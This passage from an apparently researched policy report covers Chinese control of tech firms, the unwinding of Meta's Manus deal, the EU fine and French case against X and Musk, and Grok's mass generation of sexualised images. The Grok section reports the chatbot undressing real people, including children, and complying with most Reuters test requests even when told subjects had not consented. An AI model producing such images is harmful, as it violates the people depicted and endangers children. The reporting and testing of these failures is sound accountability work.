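The officials hold these shares in the domestic companies that have the Chinese licences, while foreign investors hold shares in a parent company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands. Two directors can outvote the third, so the formal power depends on which decisions need that director's agreement. The companies rarely publish a list of those decisions. TikTok has said that ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary needed the arrangement for its news licence and that the arrangement has no effect outside China.

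A state that can already close an app in two days may not need a veto. A golden share still gives it early knowledge of the company's plans and a regular way to object before anyone has taken a public position. The company may benefit too, because a regulator with its own official on the board is less likely to be surprised. Golden shares leave the founder's votes unchanged, so they suit a state that wants to steer a controlling owner rather than remove one, as the change at Ant did.

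### What the campaign cost

The most visible loss was in market value. Alibaba's New York shares traded above $300 in October 2020 and below $70 two years later. Ant's share sale had valued it at about 2.1 trillion yuan, but its July 2023 buyback valued it at 567 billion, 27% as much. Ren wrote that the crackdown ended in multibillion-dollar losses for global investors.

The campaign caused only part of these falls. American interest rates rose steeply in 2022, which hurt technology shares everywhere. China's lockdowns and property slump cut spending on Alibaba's sites, and competitors such as Pinduoduo took customers from it. Part of Ant's lost value came from the lending rules, because a company that must hold capital like a bank is worth less than one that need not, regardless of any hostility towards its founder.

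A comparison between industries is better evidence. *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Ke Rong and colleagues, compares platform industries with others before and after China issued antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021. It finds that entrepreneurial activity fell in the industries the guidelines covered. An economy-wide slump cannot explain this, because it would have hit both groups. However, the method cannot fully separate the effect of the guidelines from that of other measures aimed at the same industries, such as the new data laws or the treatment of Didi. It also does not show whether the lost startups would have been good ones.

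Some widely cited figures are less reliable. The Financial Times reported in 2024, using the database IT Juzi, that founders started 51,302 companies in China in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023. Many startups enter a private database only when they raise money or attract attention, so its count for recent years is always too low. Venture capital was also shrinking in the United States and Europe by then. Investment and confidence in China did fall, but by much less than these figures suggest.

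### The official turn in 2025

Beijing was already trying to repair the damage by 2023. On 17 February 2025 Xi met private entrepreneurs and told them it was a good time for private companies to show what they could do. Ma sat in the front row and Xi shook his hand. Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek had startled the AI industry a few weeks earlier, was also there. In April the legislature passed a law to promote the private economy, which promises private companies equal treatment and limits officials' power to seize their property.

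Alibaba's shares rose strongly in those weeks, though investors were also excited about its AI models. The reconciliation made a difference to the companies' day-to-day business, but it did not return Ma's votes in Ant or reduce regulators' powers, which they used on an AI company a year later.

### Manus and Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, built the early version. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis, traces the business's move to Singapore. A Singapore company was set up around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. The headquarters and core team moved to Singapore in mid-2025. On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither side published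 a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

China's commerce ministry responded on 8 January 2026, after the deal was complete. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said the ministry would examine with other departments whether the purchase complied with laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 28)* (2026).

#### The reported exit bans

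Chinese law allows exit bans against, among others, criminal suspects and people whom a government department considers a threat to national security. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, reportedly called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials then told them they could not leave China but could travel freely inside it, according to the Financial Times report carried in Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026). Both men were based in Singapore and had come for the meeting, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

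Chambers notes that The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance, not a formal ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. The public evidence is therefore limited to anonymous accounts that officials told two founders to stay. The difference between guidance and a ban may have mattered little to the founders, since people are unlikely to try to leave after officials advise them not to. It matters more when judging the restriction's legality, because informal guidance leaves no document to challenge.

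The restriction resembled France's hold on Durov in its effect, but French judges had named Durov as a suspect and published the conditions. Xiao and Ji were not publicly accused of any crime. Their presence in China also gave the state the cooperation of the people who knew how Manus worked, which it could not get from Meta.

#### The order to undo the deal

On 27 April 2026 the NDRC announced that the office that reviews foreign investment for security had prohibited the purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to revoke it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) carried the statement in one sentence. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted that the NDRC gave no reasons and did not name Meta.

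The office acted under the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. These cover "direct or indirect" foreign investment in sensitive fields, including key technologies and important internet services, where the investor gains control. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that control includes a holding below 50% with enough votes to influence the board, or any other way to influence a company's staffing, finances or technology. If officials find that a completed deal threatens national security, they can order the parties to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal.

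O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's note, identifies the acquisition as the first completed deal that China ordered undone under its security review measures. It also explains why officials chose a security review. Export-control and data rules could stop a transfer of technology but gave regulators no power over who owned the company. The competition authority could have reviewed the purchase, but it would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish a decision with its reasons. The security review required neither, and Chinese law allows no appeal against its result.

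Jurisdiction was the weak point in the NDRC's case, because an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Chambers notes that the NDRC prohibited the acquisition of the Manus "project", which let it treat the Beijing research, the team's move abroad and the sale as one continuous matter rooted in China. On that reading, Meta had invested indirectly in a Chinese business. This is a reconstruction, since the NDRC did not explain how the law applied to the sale, but it fits the facts, including that Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025.

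Other governments have used similar reasoning. The United States made ByteDance give up control of TikTok's American business over similar worries about data and foreign influence, and European competition law covers foreign mergers that affect the European market. But the procedure differed, because TikTok's owner could read Congress's reasons and argue its case up to the Supreme Court, while Manus and Meta could do neither. The Chinese rules provide for consultation and conditional approval before a prohibition. Chambers suggests that the order probably followed a failed negotiation, though nothing published shows whether one took place.

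The government itself seems to have doubted that existing law was sufficient, because it issued a new regulation a month later. On 1 June the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its first regulation on outbound investment, according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026). It took effect on 1 July. Free Malaysia Today's *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reported that the regulation gave China its first comprehensive legal basis for forcing companies to undo such deals, and that exports of restricted technology, services or data would need authorisation.

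#### How the parties complied

Zuckerberg, as Meta's controlling owner, could have refused, and the penalty under the measures is little more than a mark on the offender's credit record, but Meta complied. It had about $18 billion in revenue from China in 2024, according to its annual accounts, mostly from companies there that advertise to foreigners, so defying Beijing could have cost it many times the price of Manus. Meta also complied because Manus's two founders were in China. It had bought Manus largely for its team, and the company would have been worth less to Meta if the founders could not leave.

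Meta shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems at the start of June (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it would become independent again and that some data they had created since the sale would be deleted later that month, though users could make backups first. Tencent, ZhenFund, Sequoia China and other earlier shareholders bought the company back for $2 billion, a person close to Manus told Caixin (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September with Xiao, Ji and the third founder, Zhang Tao, in charge (Caixin, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026).

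The state therefore got the reversal it ordered about four months after the decision and eight months after the sale. If the $2 billion figure is right, Meta recovered roughly what it had paid and lost mainly time and an agent it had already built into its products. The early investors had to give back the money or find it elsewhere. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta kept anything it learned in the five months when Manus's staff and systems were connected to its own, and reversing the sale could not make engineers on either side forget each other's methods.

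The lasting effect was on other founders. Chinese startups rolled back plans to move abroad for foreign money or partners, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* (2026). Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported that in May officials began requiring prior approval for foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Beijing would count both as gains, because it wanted the technology and the engineers to stay. But founders who expect this treatment have a reason to leave before writing any code in China. The rules reached Manus through its Beijing origins, and they would be much harder to apply to a company that started abroad.

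## X and Elon Musk before the European Union and the French courts

X's owner and parent companies are in the United States, so European authorities could not do to X what Beijing did to Ant. The European Union and France are host states for X, and both pursued Elon Musk personally. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined X €120 million and made Musk personally liable for all of it. X and Musk appealed, but in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its breaches. Prosecutors in Paris opened a criminal case and summoned Musk for questioning, but he did not come.

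### Three breaches of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services in the EU and puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. X had about 95 million by April 2025. Peers (2025), in *The Digital Service’s Act Main Character*, noted that the EU published the Act on the day Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, in October 2022. Legislators therefore did not design it around him, although Peers thought the way he ran X illustrated many of their reasons for regulating.

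The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and told the company in July 2024 that it suspected three breaches. In December 2025 it confirmed all three and set a separate fine for each, according to its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025).

| Duty | What the Commission found | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Do not deceive users through the design of the service | X sold the blue "verified" checkmark without properly checking who the buyers were | €45 million |
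| Keep a searchable public archive of advertisements | The archive was slow, incomplete and hard to search | €35 million |
| Give qualified researchers access to public data | X rejected or delayed applications and banned researchers from collecting the data themselves | €40 million |

Before Musk bought Twitter, the company gave blue checkmarks to well-known people whose identity it had confirmed. In November 2022 it began selling the mark for about $8 a month, and impostors soon used it to pose as Donald Trump and the drug company Eli Lilly. X later added some checks, but *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that its reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each account. X argued that users knew the mark's meaning had changed, and that Twitter's old system had made mistakes too. Many users probably did know, since the change was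 front-page news. But X had kept the old symbol and the word "verified", and users needed three clicks to find out what they now meant.

X's advertising archive made people wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds for every report, even an empty one, because the search tool paused for a hundred checks of two seconds each. A French study found in the archive only 58% of the advertisements that a sample of users had seen. X approved none of the applications from researchers for data access before 26 January 2024, five months after the duty to provide it began, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of them.

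None of the three fines concerned which posts X allowed. ADF International, a campaign group that supports X's appeal, calls the DSA a censorship law in its press release *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). The Act does require platforms to deal with illegal content, and Tech Policy Press reported that the Commission was still investigating X's handling of it when it fined X. That inquiry could raise a real dispute about free expression, but a slow search tool does not seem to raise one.

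X could also have tried to settle. On the day of the fine, TikTok avoided a penalty over its own advertising archive by making binding commitments to improve it. Musk claimed in 2024 that the Commission had offered X an "illegal secret deal" to avoid a fine by censoring quietly. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, replied that X's own team had asked how the settlement procedure worked.

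### How large the fine could have been

For each breach, the Commission can fine a large platform's provider up to 6% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year. The maximum fine depends on whose revenue the Commission counts.

Suppose a platform company has a turnover of €2.5 billion, and its owner also controls other businesses that bring the whole group's turnover to €20 billion. If the Commission counts only the platform company's turnover, the cap on fines is 6% of €2.5 billion, or €150 million. If it counts the group's turnover, the cap rises to €1.2 billion.

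The same choice affects the daily penalties that the Commission can impose on a company that disobeys its decision. These can reach 5% of average daily turnover, which in the hypothetical is about €340,000 a day for the platform alone and €2.7 million a day for the group.

For X, the Commission chose the larger base in principle, holding that the relevant turnover was that of the single economic unit "ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk". But it never calculated that turnover, because X supplied only the figure for X Holdings, the American parent of the company that runs X in Europe. The Commission didn't need more, because the three fines together came to less than 6% of X Holdings' turnover, which must therefore have been at least €2 billion in 2024. The fine was lower than expected, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the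 Commission had not based it on the revenues of Musk's other companies.

The Commission also lowered the fine because this was its first such decision under a new law. It still wrote that the amount had to be significant for a group of that size, then called it both a small share of turnover and a sufficient deterrent. Those claims are difficult to reconcile. AzerNEWS's *Musk appeals to court to overturn EU's €120M fine* (2026) put Musk's wealth at $788.7 billion. The fine was about 0.018% of that, equivalent to fining someone with $100,000 about $18.

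X's refusal to supply the group's turnover would matter more if the Commission wanted a fine near the cap. Withholding the figure may no longer work, because SpaceX has since bought Musk's AI company xAI, and X with it, and now publishes accounts as a listed company. The Commission could also use SpaceX's turnover to calculate a future fine on X simply because SpaceX is the parent, whatever the courts decide about Musk himself. SpaceX's outside investors, who have a claim to more than half of its profits, would then bear part of the fine.

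### How the Commission reached Musk

The DSA places its duties on the "provider" of a service but does not define the word. X argued that the only provider was its Irish subsidiary, X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs the platform in the EU. The Commission decided that X Holdings, X.AI Holdings (which had owned X Holdings since March 2025) and Musk were also providers. It made all four jointly and severally liable, so it can demand the full €120 million fine from any one of them.

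The Commission borrowed the theory from competition law, where EU courts treat several legally separate companies as a single economic unit if one of them decides how the others behave. If a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the courts presume that it controls the subsidiary's conduct unless the parent proves otherwise. This presumption covered X Holdings and X.AI Holdings. The Commission reasoned that the DSA would be easy to evade if it bound only a subsidiary that carried out decisions made elsewhere. The DSA also sets fines by the provider's economic capacity, which suggests that legislators had the whole business in mind.

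Musk did not own all of X, so the Commission had to show that he controlled it. It relied on X's own answer to an earlier request, which said that Musk "ultimately controls X Holdings Corp.", and on an American court order that described him as chairman, sole director and controlling shareholder after the takeover. It also cited posts in which Musk announced the new checkmarks and defended charging for access to the platform's data, the changes behind two of the three breaches. A regulator would have much less evidence of control if an owner left such announcements to his managers.

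In May 2025, X told the Commission that its Irish subsidiary would have "exclusive decision-making authority" over X in the EU. A year earlier, X's Brazilian subsidiary had told Alexandre de Moraes that it had no power over the platform. Both statements could be true, because the two subsidiaries had different roles. But if the authorities had accepted both, neither Musk nor his other companies would have had to answer for X.

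#### Comparison with the Brazilian theory

Moraes held Starlink liable for X's fines because Musk ran both. In July 2024 the Commission came close to this position when it described X's provider as a "Musk Group" that included SpaceX, the tunnelling company Boring and the brain-implant company Neuralink. X objected that these companies had nothing to do with the platform. It relied on *Sumal*, a 2021 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a subsidiary is liable for its parent's breach only if its own business is connected with the breach.

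By December 2025 the Commission had dropped the three companies from its definition of the provider. In response to *Sumal*, it argued that the court requires such a connection to hold a subsidiary liable for its parent's offence, but not to hold liable whoever controls the offender. Musk controls X, whereas SpaceX was then a separate company under his control. So the Commission had a much sounder basis for naming Musk than Moraes had for holding Starlink liable. SpaceX's revenue presumably still counted towards the cap, but it made no difference to this fine.

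### The appeals in Luxembourg

X and its affiliates filed their challenges at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg in February 2026. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) lists three cases, one brought by X's Irish subsidiary and X Holdings (T-114/26), one by X.AI Holdings (T-120/26) and one by Musk himself (T-121/26). X alleged breaches of its rights of defence and bias by the Commission, while Musk asked the court to annul the decision and award him costs.

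EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the official notice of the X.AI Holdings case, sets out the fullest public version of the arguments. X.AI Holdings says the Commission had designated only the Irish company under the Act, so the extra duties could not bind anyone else. It says the single-economic-unit theory is an exception to the rule that people answer only for their own conduct, and that courts should not extend it to a new field unless legislators tell them to. The company also argues that, even if the theory applied, the Commission could not use it against a separate legal person that had not misused the corporate form.

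That last argument would protect almost any controlling owner. Hardly anyone sets up a holding company in order to break the Act, so a regulator that had to prove misuse would rarely reach the person who gave the instructions. The argument about legislators is harder to dismiss. The Act refers to competition law when it defines turnover, which supports counting a whole group's revenue towards the cap, but it contains no similar reference for deciding who is liable. In *ILVA*, in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the maximum fine for a data protection breach depends on the turnover of the whole economic unit. That ruling was about the size of a fine, so the Commission needs the General Court to go further to keep Musk on the list.

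The Court of Justice has at least accepted that a person can belong to such a unit. In its 1984 *Hydrotherm* judgment, it treated a man and the firms he controlled as one undertaking. But that was a competition case about an agreement and did not involve a fine on the man.

X.AI Holdings also argues that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed and never gave it a proper chance to answer the preliminary findings. The breaches began in August 2023 and had lasted 27 months by the time of the decision, but the company acquired X only in March 2025, after about 19 of those months. It did not own X when the Commission sent out the preliminary findings in July 2024. Musk can't make the same arguments, because he controlled X throughout and the findings named him. If the court agreed with X.AI Holdings, it could remove the company from the decision and leave the others liable for the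 full amount, so the Commission would lose very little.

### American support for Musk

On 24 September 2026 the United States applied to join the cases brought by X and Musk. EU member states can join a case by right, but anyone else must show an interest in the result. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the United States wants to protect companies from enforcement by foreign states outside their own territory, and to preserve the corporate veil between companies and their shareholders. The department objected that the Commission had brought in Musk as a private individual, along with companies of his unconnected to X.

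Brett Shumate, the assistant attorney general who announced the application, said the Commission was trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That describes X poorly, since it has an Irish subsidiary and tens of millions of European users. It fits the parent companies better, but EU competition law has held foreign parents liable for their European subsidiaries for decades. The Commission at most counted the unrelated companies towards a cap that it never came near. The objection to Musk's personal liability is the strongest part of the application, because the DSA's wording gives least support to that liability.

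Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and was ready to defend its case in court. They noted that the Justice Department had gone to court on the side of a Musk company for the second time in three months. An intervener can only support one party's case, so the United States would be heard but would not control the appeals. The General Court often takes two years or more to decide a dispute of this size.

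On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor. Only Breton had held EU office, which he left in September 2024, although some reports called all five EU officials. In August 2024 he had publicly warned Musk about the DSA before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The other four were campaigners: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German group HateAid.

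None of the five had decided on the fine. The bans were much milder than the financial sanctions on Moraes. They may still discourage campaigners, who often need to travel to the United States and don't have a government's support. The bans did not persuade the Commission to withdraw the fine.

### What X has paid and changed

Musk reacted to the fine by calling for the abolition of the EU, as Pinsent Masons' *European Commission slaps X with €120 million fine* reported, and X's head of product closed the Commission's advertising account on the platform. In its formal dealings X behaved more like an ordinary company, appealing to the courts and sending the Commission a plan.

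The Commission had given X three months to pay. A company that appeals can instead provide a bank guarantee, which the bank pays out if the appeal fails. It is unclear which X and Musk chose. Either would secure the money without a seizure like Brazil's. If they had done neither, the Commission could have asked Irish courts to collect from the subsidiary in Dublin. Collecting from Musk in the United States would be far harder, because American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign fines. Naming him therefore adds little to the Commission's chance of being paid, at least while the Irish company has money.

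An appeal to the General Court does not suspend a decision, so X also had to start correcting the breaches. It had 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark, and 90 working days to fix it and to submit an action plan for the advertising archive and researchers' access. The 90-day deadline fell in about April 2026. On 15 July the Commission accepted X's plan, according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

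The threat of daily penalties probably did more than the fine to make X submit the plan, because X owed the €120 million either way. On a turnover of €2 billion, the daily penalty could reach about €270,000, or nearly €100 million over a year. The Commission had also claimed the right to count the turnover of Musk's other companies, which could have made the penalty several times higher.

Even after accepting X's plan, the Commission can impose daily penalties if an audit shows that X has done too little to carry it out. Researchers will only know that the plan has worked when they can get the data. The Commission accepted the plan more than seven months after the fine and 31 months after it opened proceedings, whereas X gave way in Brazil after 39 days. But Europeans kept the service throughout, and the Commission did not have to threaten any employee with arrest.

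The Commission does not seem to have fined X a second time by late 2026, though it had opened a further inquiry into images made by X's chatbot, Grok. X is no longer the only company fined under the DSA. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had approved Temu's plan after fining the Chinese-founded shopping site €200 million.

### The criminal case in Paris

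French prosecutors began looking into X in January 2025, and in July Laure Beccuau's office gave the case to the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces. The prosecutors suspected that X had manipulated its algorithm and fraudulently extracted users' data. Musk called the inquiry politically motivated. He had some reason to question its legal basis, because France wrote the offences mainly to punish hackers, and it is not obvious how a company can hack its own system.

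The prosecutors then widened the case to include suspected complicity in possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images, sexual deepfakes, and denial of crimes against humanity. On 3 February 2026 gendarmes searched X's Paris offices with officers from Europol, the EU's police agency, present (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutors' office, also led the inquiry in which police arrested Pavel Durov.

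Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to interviews on 20 April as the people who had run the platform in fact and in law. Neither came. The summons was for an *audition libre*, a voluntary interview that a suspect may leave at any time, so Musk's absence was a snub but hardly open defiance of a binding order. The prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation.

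On 7 May prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, X.AI Holdings, X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In late August, Brousse was still calling for this in a forthcoming book about her work. Prosecutors may ask judges for this, but arguing for it in a book before the judges decide makes it easier for Musk to claim that the case is political.

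#### How a warrant can replace the suspect

Judges normally question a suspect before placing him under formal investigation, but a suspect who lives abroad cannot block a French case just by staying there. The judges can issue an arrest warrant for a suspect who lives outside France or has fled. If the police report that they could not find him, French law treats him as under formal investigation when the judges close the case, and they can send him to trial.

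A court could then try Musk in his absence. If it convicted him, he could ask for a new trial once he learned of the verdict, so the first judgment would not necessarily be final. That judgment could still carry a prison sentence, and the court could issue another warrant to enforce it.

Neither a warrant nor a conviction would allow French officers to arrest Musk in the United States. The extradition treaty between the two countries does not oblige either to hand over its own citizens, and an administration that has gone to court to oppose a fine on Musk is very unlikely to surrender him. He would be at much greater risk within the EU. France could issue a European arrest warrant, which courts in the other member states must carry out unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Musk could then be arrested if he visited Tesla's factory near Berlin.

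The companies have more to lose in the short term. Before any trial, French judges can require a company under formal investigation to deposit money as security and can bar it from some of its activities. A court can fine a convicted company up to five times the maximum for a person. X has an office and advertisers in France, so these measures could affect it even if Musk never returned.

Brousse also sought help from Musk's home state, sending two reports to American authorities on 17 March 2026. One, about possible market manipulation, went to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The regulator could question Musk without waiting for him to travel, but it has no duty to act on a foreign prosecutor's suspicions.

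France has therefore put much less pressure on Musk than it did on Durov. Musk has seen what happened to Durov, and he can probably avoid a French courtroom as long as he stays out of Europe.

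## xAI, the Grok images and the Mississippi turbines

The sexual deepfakes in the Paris case came from Grok, the chatbot that Musk's AI company, xAI, develops and runs on X. Around New Year 2026, Grok posted sexualised pictures of real people, including children, on X. Three countries blocked the chatbot, several others opened inquiries, and xAI restricted it twice within a week. The British and EU inquiries were still open eleven months later. xAI also faces a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power its data centre in Mississippi, and the US government has sided with xAI.

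### How the images spread

Grok has a public account on X. Users could show it a photo of someone and ask it to change the person's clothes or pose, and Grok would post the result publicly. A new editing feature made this easy in late December 2025 (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine, according to a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

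xAI had built a more permissive product than its competitors. It added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, TechSpot reported. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cited internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of that year. When Reuters reporters later gave near-identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused, so refusing was clearly possible.

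The Times used AI models to classify 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. It concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that 65%, or about three million, showed sexualised women, men or children.

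The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH counted underwear and swimwear as sexualised, so some of these images may not meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although Vergnolle describes them that way. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of some 20,000 Grok images, sexual or not, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

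None of these methods could show who had consented, and some users presumably asked for pictures of themselves. CCDH is also an opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023. But the Times reached its lower figure independently, so well over a million sexualised images seems a safe estimate.

### Musk's first response

X initially blamed its users. A spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Many news outlets also quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" from a post that Grok had generated. Belanger (2026), in *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing*, criticised reporters for treating Grok as a company spokesperson.

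On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history and did not mention the images. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor. When Reuters sent detailed questions, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

Musk insulted the authorities in public, but his companies X and xAI did not openly defy them. Ofcom, the British regulator, wrote to X on 5 January demanding an explanation by 9 January, and both companies replied on time, according to Ofcom (2026).

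### What governments did and what xAI changed

| Date in January 2026 | What governments did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India gave X 72 hours to review Grok's safeguards | |
| 5 | Ofcom set a deadline of 9 January | |
| 8–9 | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | Limited image-making by Grok's account on X to paying users; replied to Ofcom |
| 10 | Indonesia blocked Grok | |
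| 11 | Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI | Stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing; announced further limits in some countries |
| 16 | The Philippines blocked Grok; California ordered X and xAI to stop | |
| 26 | The European Commission opened formal proceedings | |

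The three Asian governments blocked Grok but left the rest of X running, so their citizens lost much less than Brazilians did in 2024. Malaysia's regulator had complained that X relied mainly on users to report the images. It lifted its block on 23 January, saying X had added safety measures. The Philippines restored access around the same time, after xAI promised to deal with the image tools that had raised concerns about children.

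Indonesia did not lift its block until 1 February, after X sent the government a letter setting out steps to prevent misuse. Officials said they would block Grok again if they found further violations. The blocks lasted between about one and three weeks. Each government accepted a promise or a partial fix without publishing a test that xAI had to pass.

### Whether the limits worked

xAI made three kinds of change, and they worked to different degrees.

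The first restriction required people on X to have a subscription before Grok's account would make or edit images. The separate Grok app still did both for free, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January. The number of images on X fell sharply, but Belanger reported that some free editing was still possible. The subscription requirement also does nothing for the person in the photo. Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026) reported that critics called the change "insulting" and "not effective".

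The second change, on 14 January, also covered paying users. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), X said it had technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The change did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

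X also announced geographic limits in places "where such content is illegal" but did not name the places, so outsiders cannot easily check whether xAI kept that promise.

In the most systematic test, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests.

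The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but the drop could easily be chance because there were so few requests. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed the model, and xAI did not answer. No public evidence shows that xAI retrained Grok in January to refuse such requests. A company can add a filter much faster than it can retrain a model, but a filter on one account does not block requests made through other routes.

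The reporters did not ask for full nudity and did not test what users in Malaysia or Indonesia could do. Men seem to have had less protection than women. A reporter for The Verge got Grok to undress photos of himself for free in the app, on X and on a website that did not require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

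### Which pressure came before each change

The first limit on Grok's image generation came the day before Ofcom's deadline. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* (2026) reported that British ministers had just warned that X could face heavy fines or a block. The European Commission had ordered X to preserve evidence, but no government had yet imposed a block.

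Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation, between the first limit and the second. California's attorney general opened his investigation just before X announced the second limit, according to LexisNexis' *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). California could reach xAI's headquarters and staff, which Indonesia and Malaysia could not. All this happened within five days, so it is impossible to say which step mattered most.

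Private companies may also have influenced xAI. On 9 January, American lawmakers wrote to Apple and Google asking them to drop X and Grok from their app stores. Losing the stores would have hurt Musk far more than losing Grok's users in three countries, and a private warning from Apple might never have become public. Advertisers are a weaker explanation, because there were no reports of a large new boycott and X was boasting about its traffic. Lawsuits came too late to explain the first two changes directly, though xAI's lawyers could surely have foreseen them. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued the company on 15 January.

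The geographic limits are the best evidence that governments influenced the company. An advertiser or app store would want the images gone everywhere, but a company worried about national laws has a reason to act country by country. Restricting the public account first fits any of these explanations, since the public posts attracted the press, advertisers and regulators.

### The inquiries since January

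#### Britain

Ofcom soon found that the Online Safety Act covered only part of the problem. The Act regulates what users share with each other, what search services return and pornography. Ofcom explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app, because the Act mostly doesn't cover a chatbot's private replies to one user (Ofcom 2026). xAI had restricted Grok's public account, which the Act covers, but left the app open. The same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation of both companies. Data protection law covers how xAI used people's photos, wherever the resulting images appeared. A law that took effect on 6 February made it a crime to create such images of adults or to ask for them, but it mainly exposes users to prosecution.

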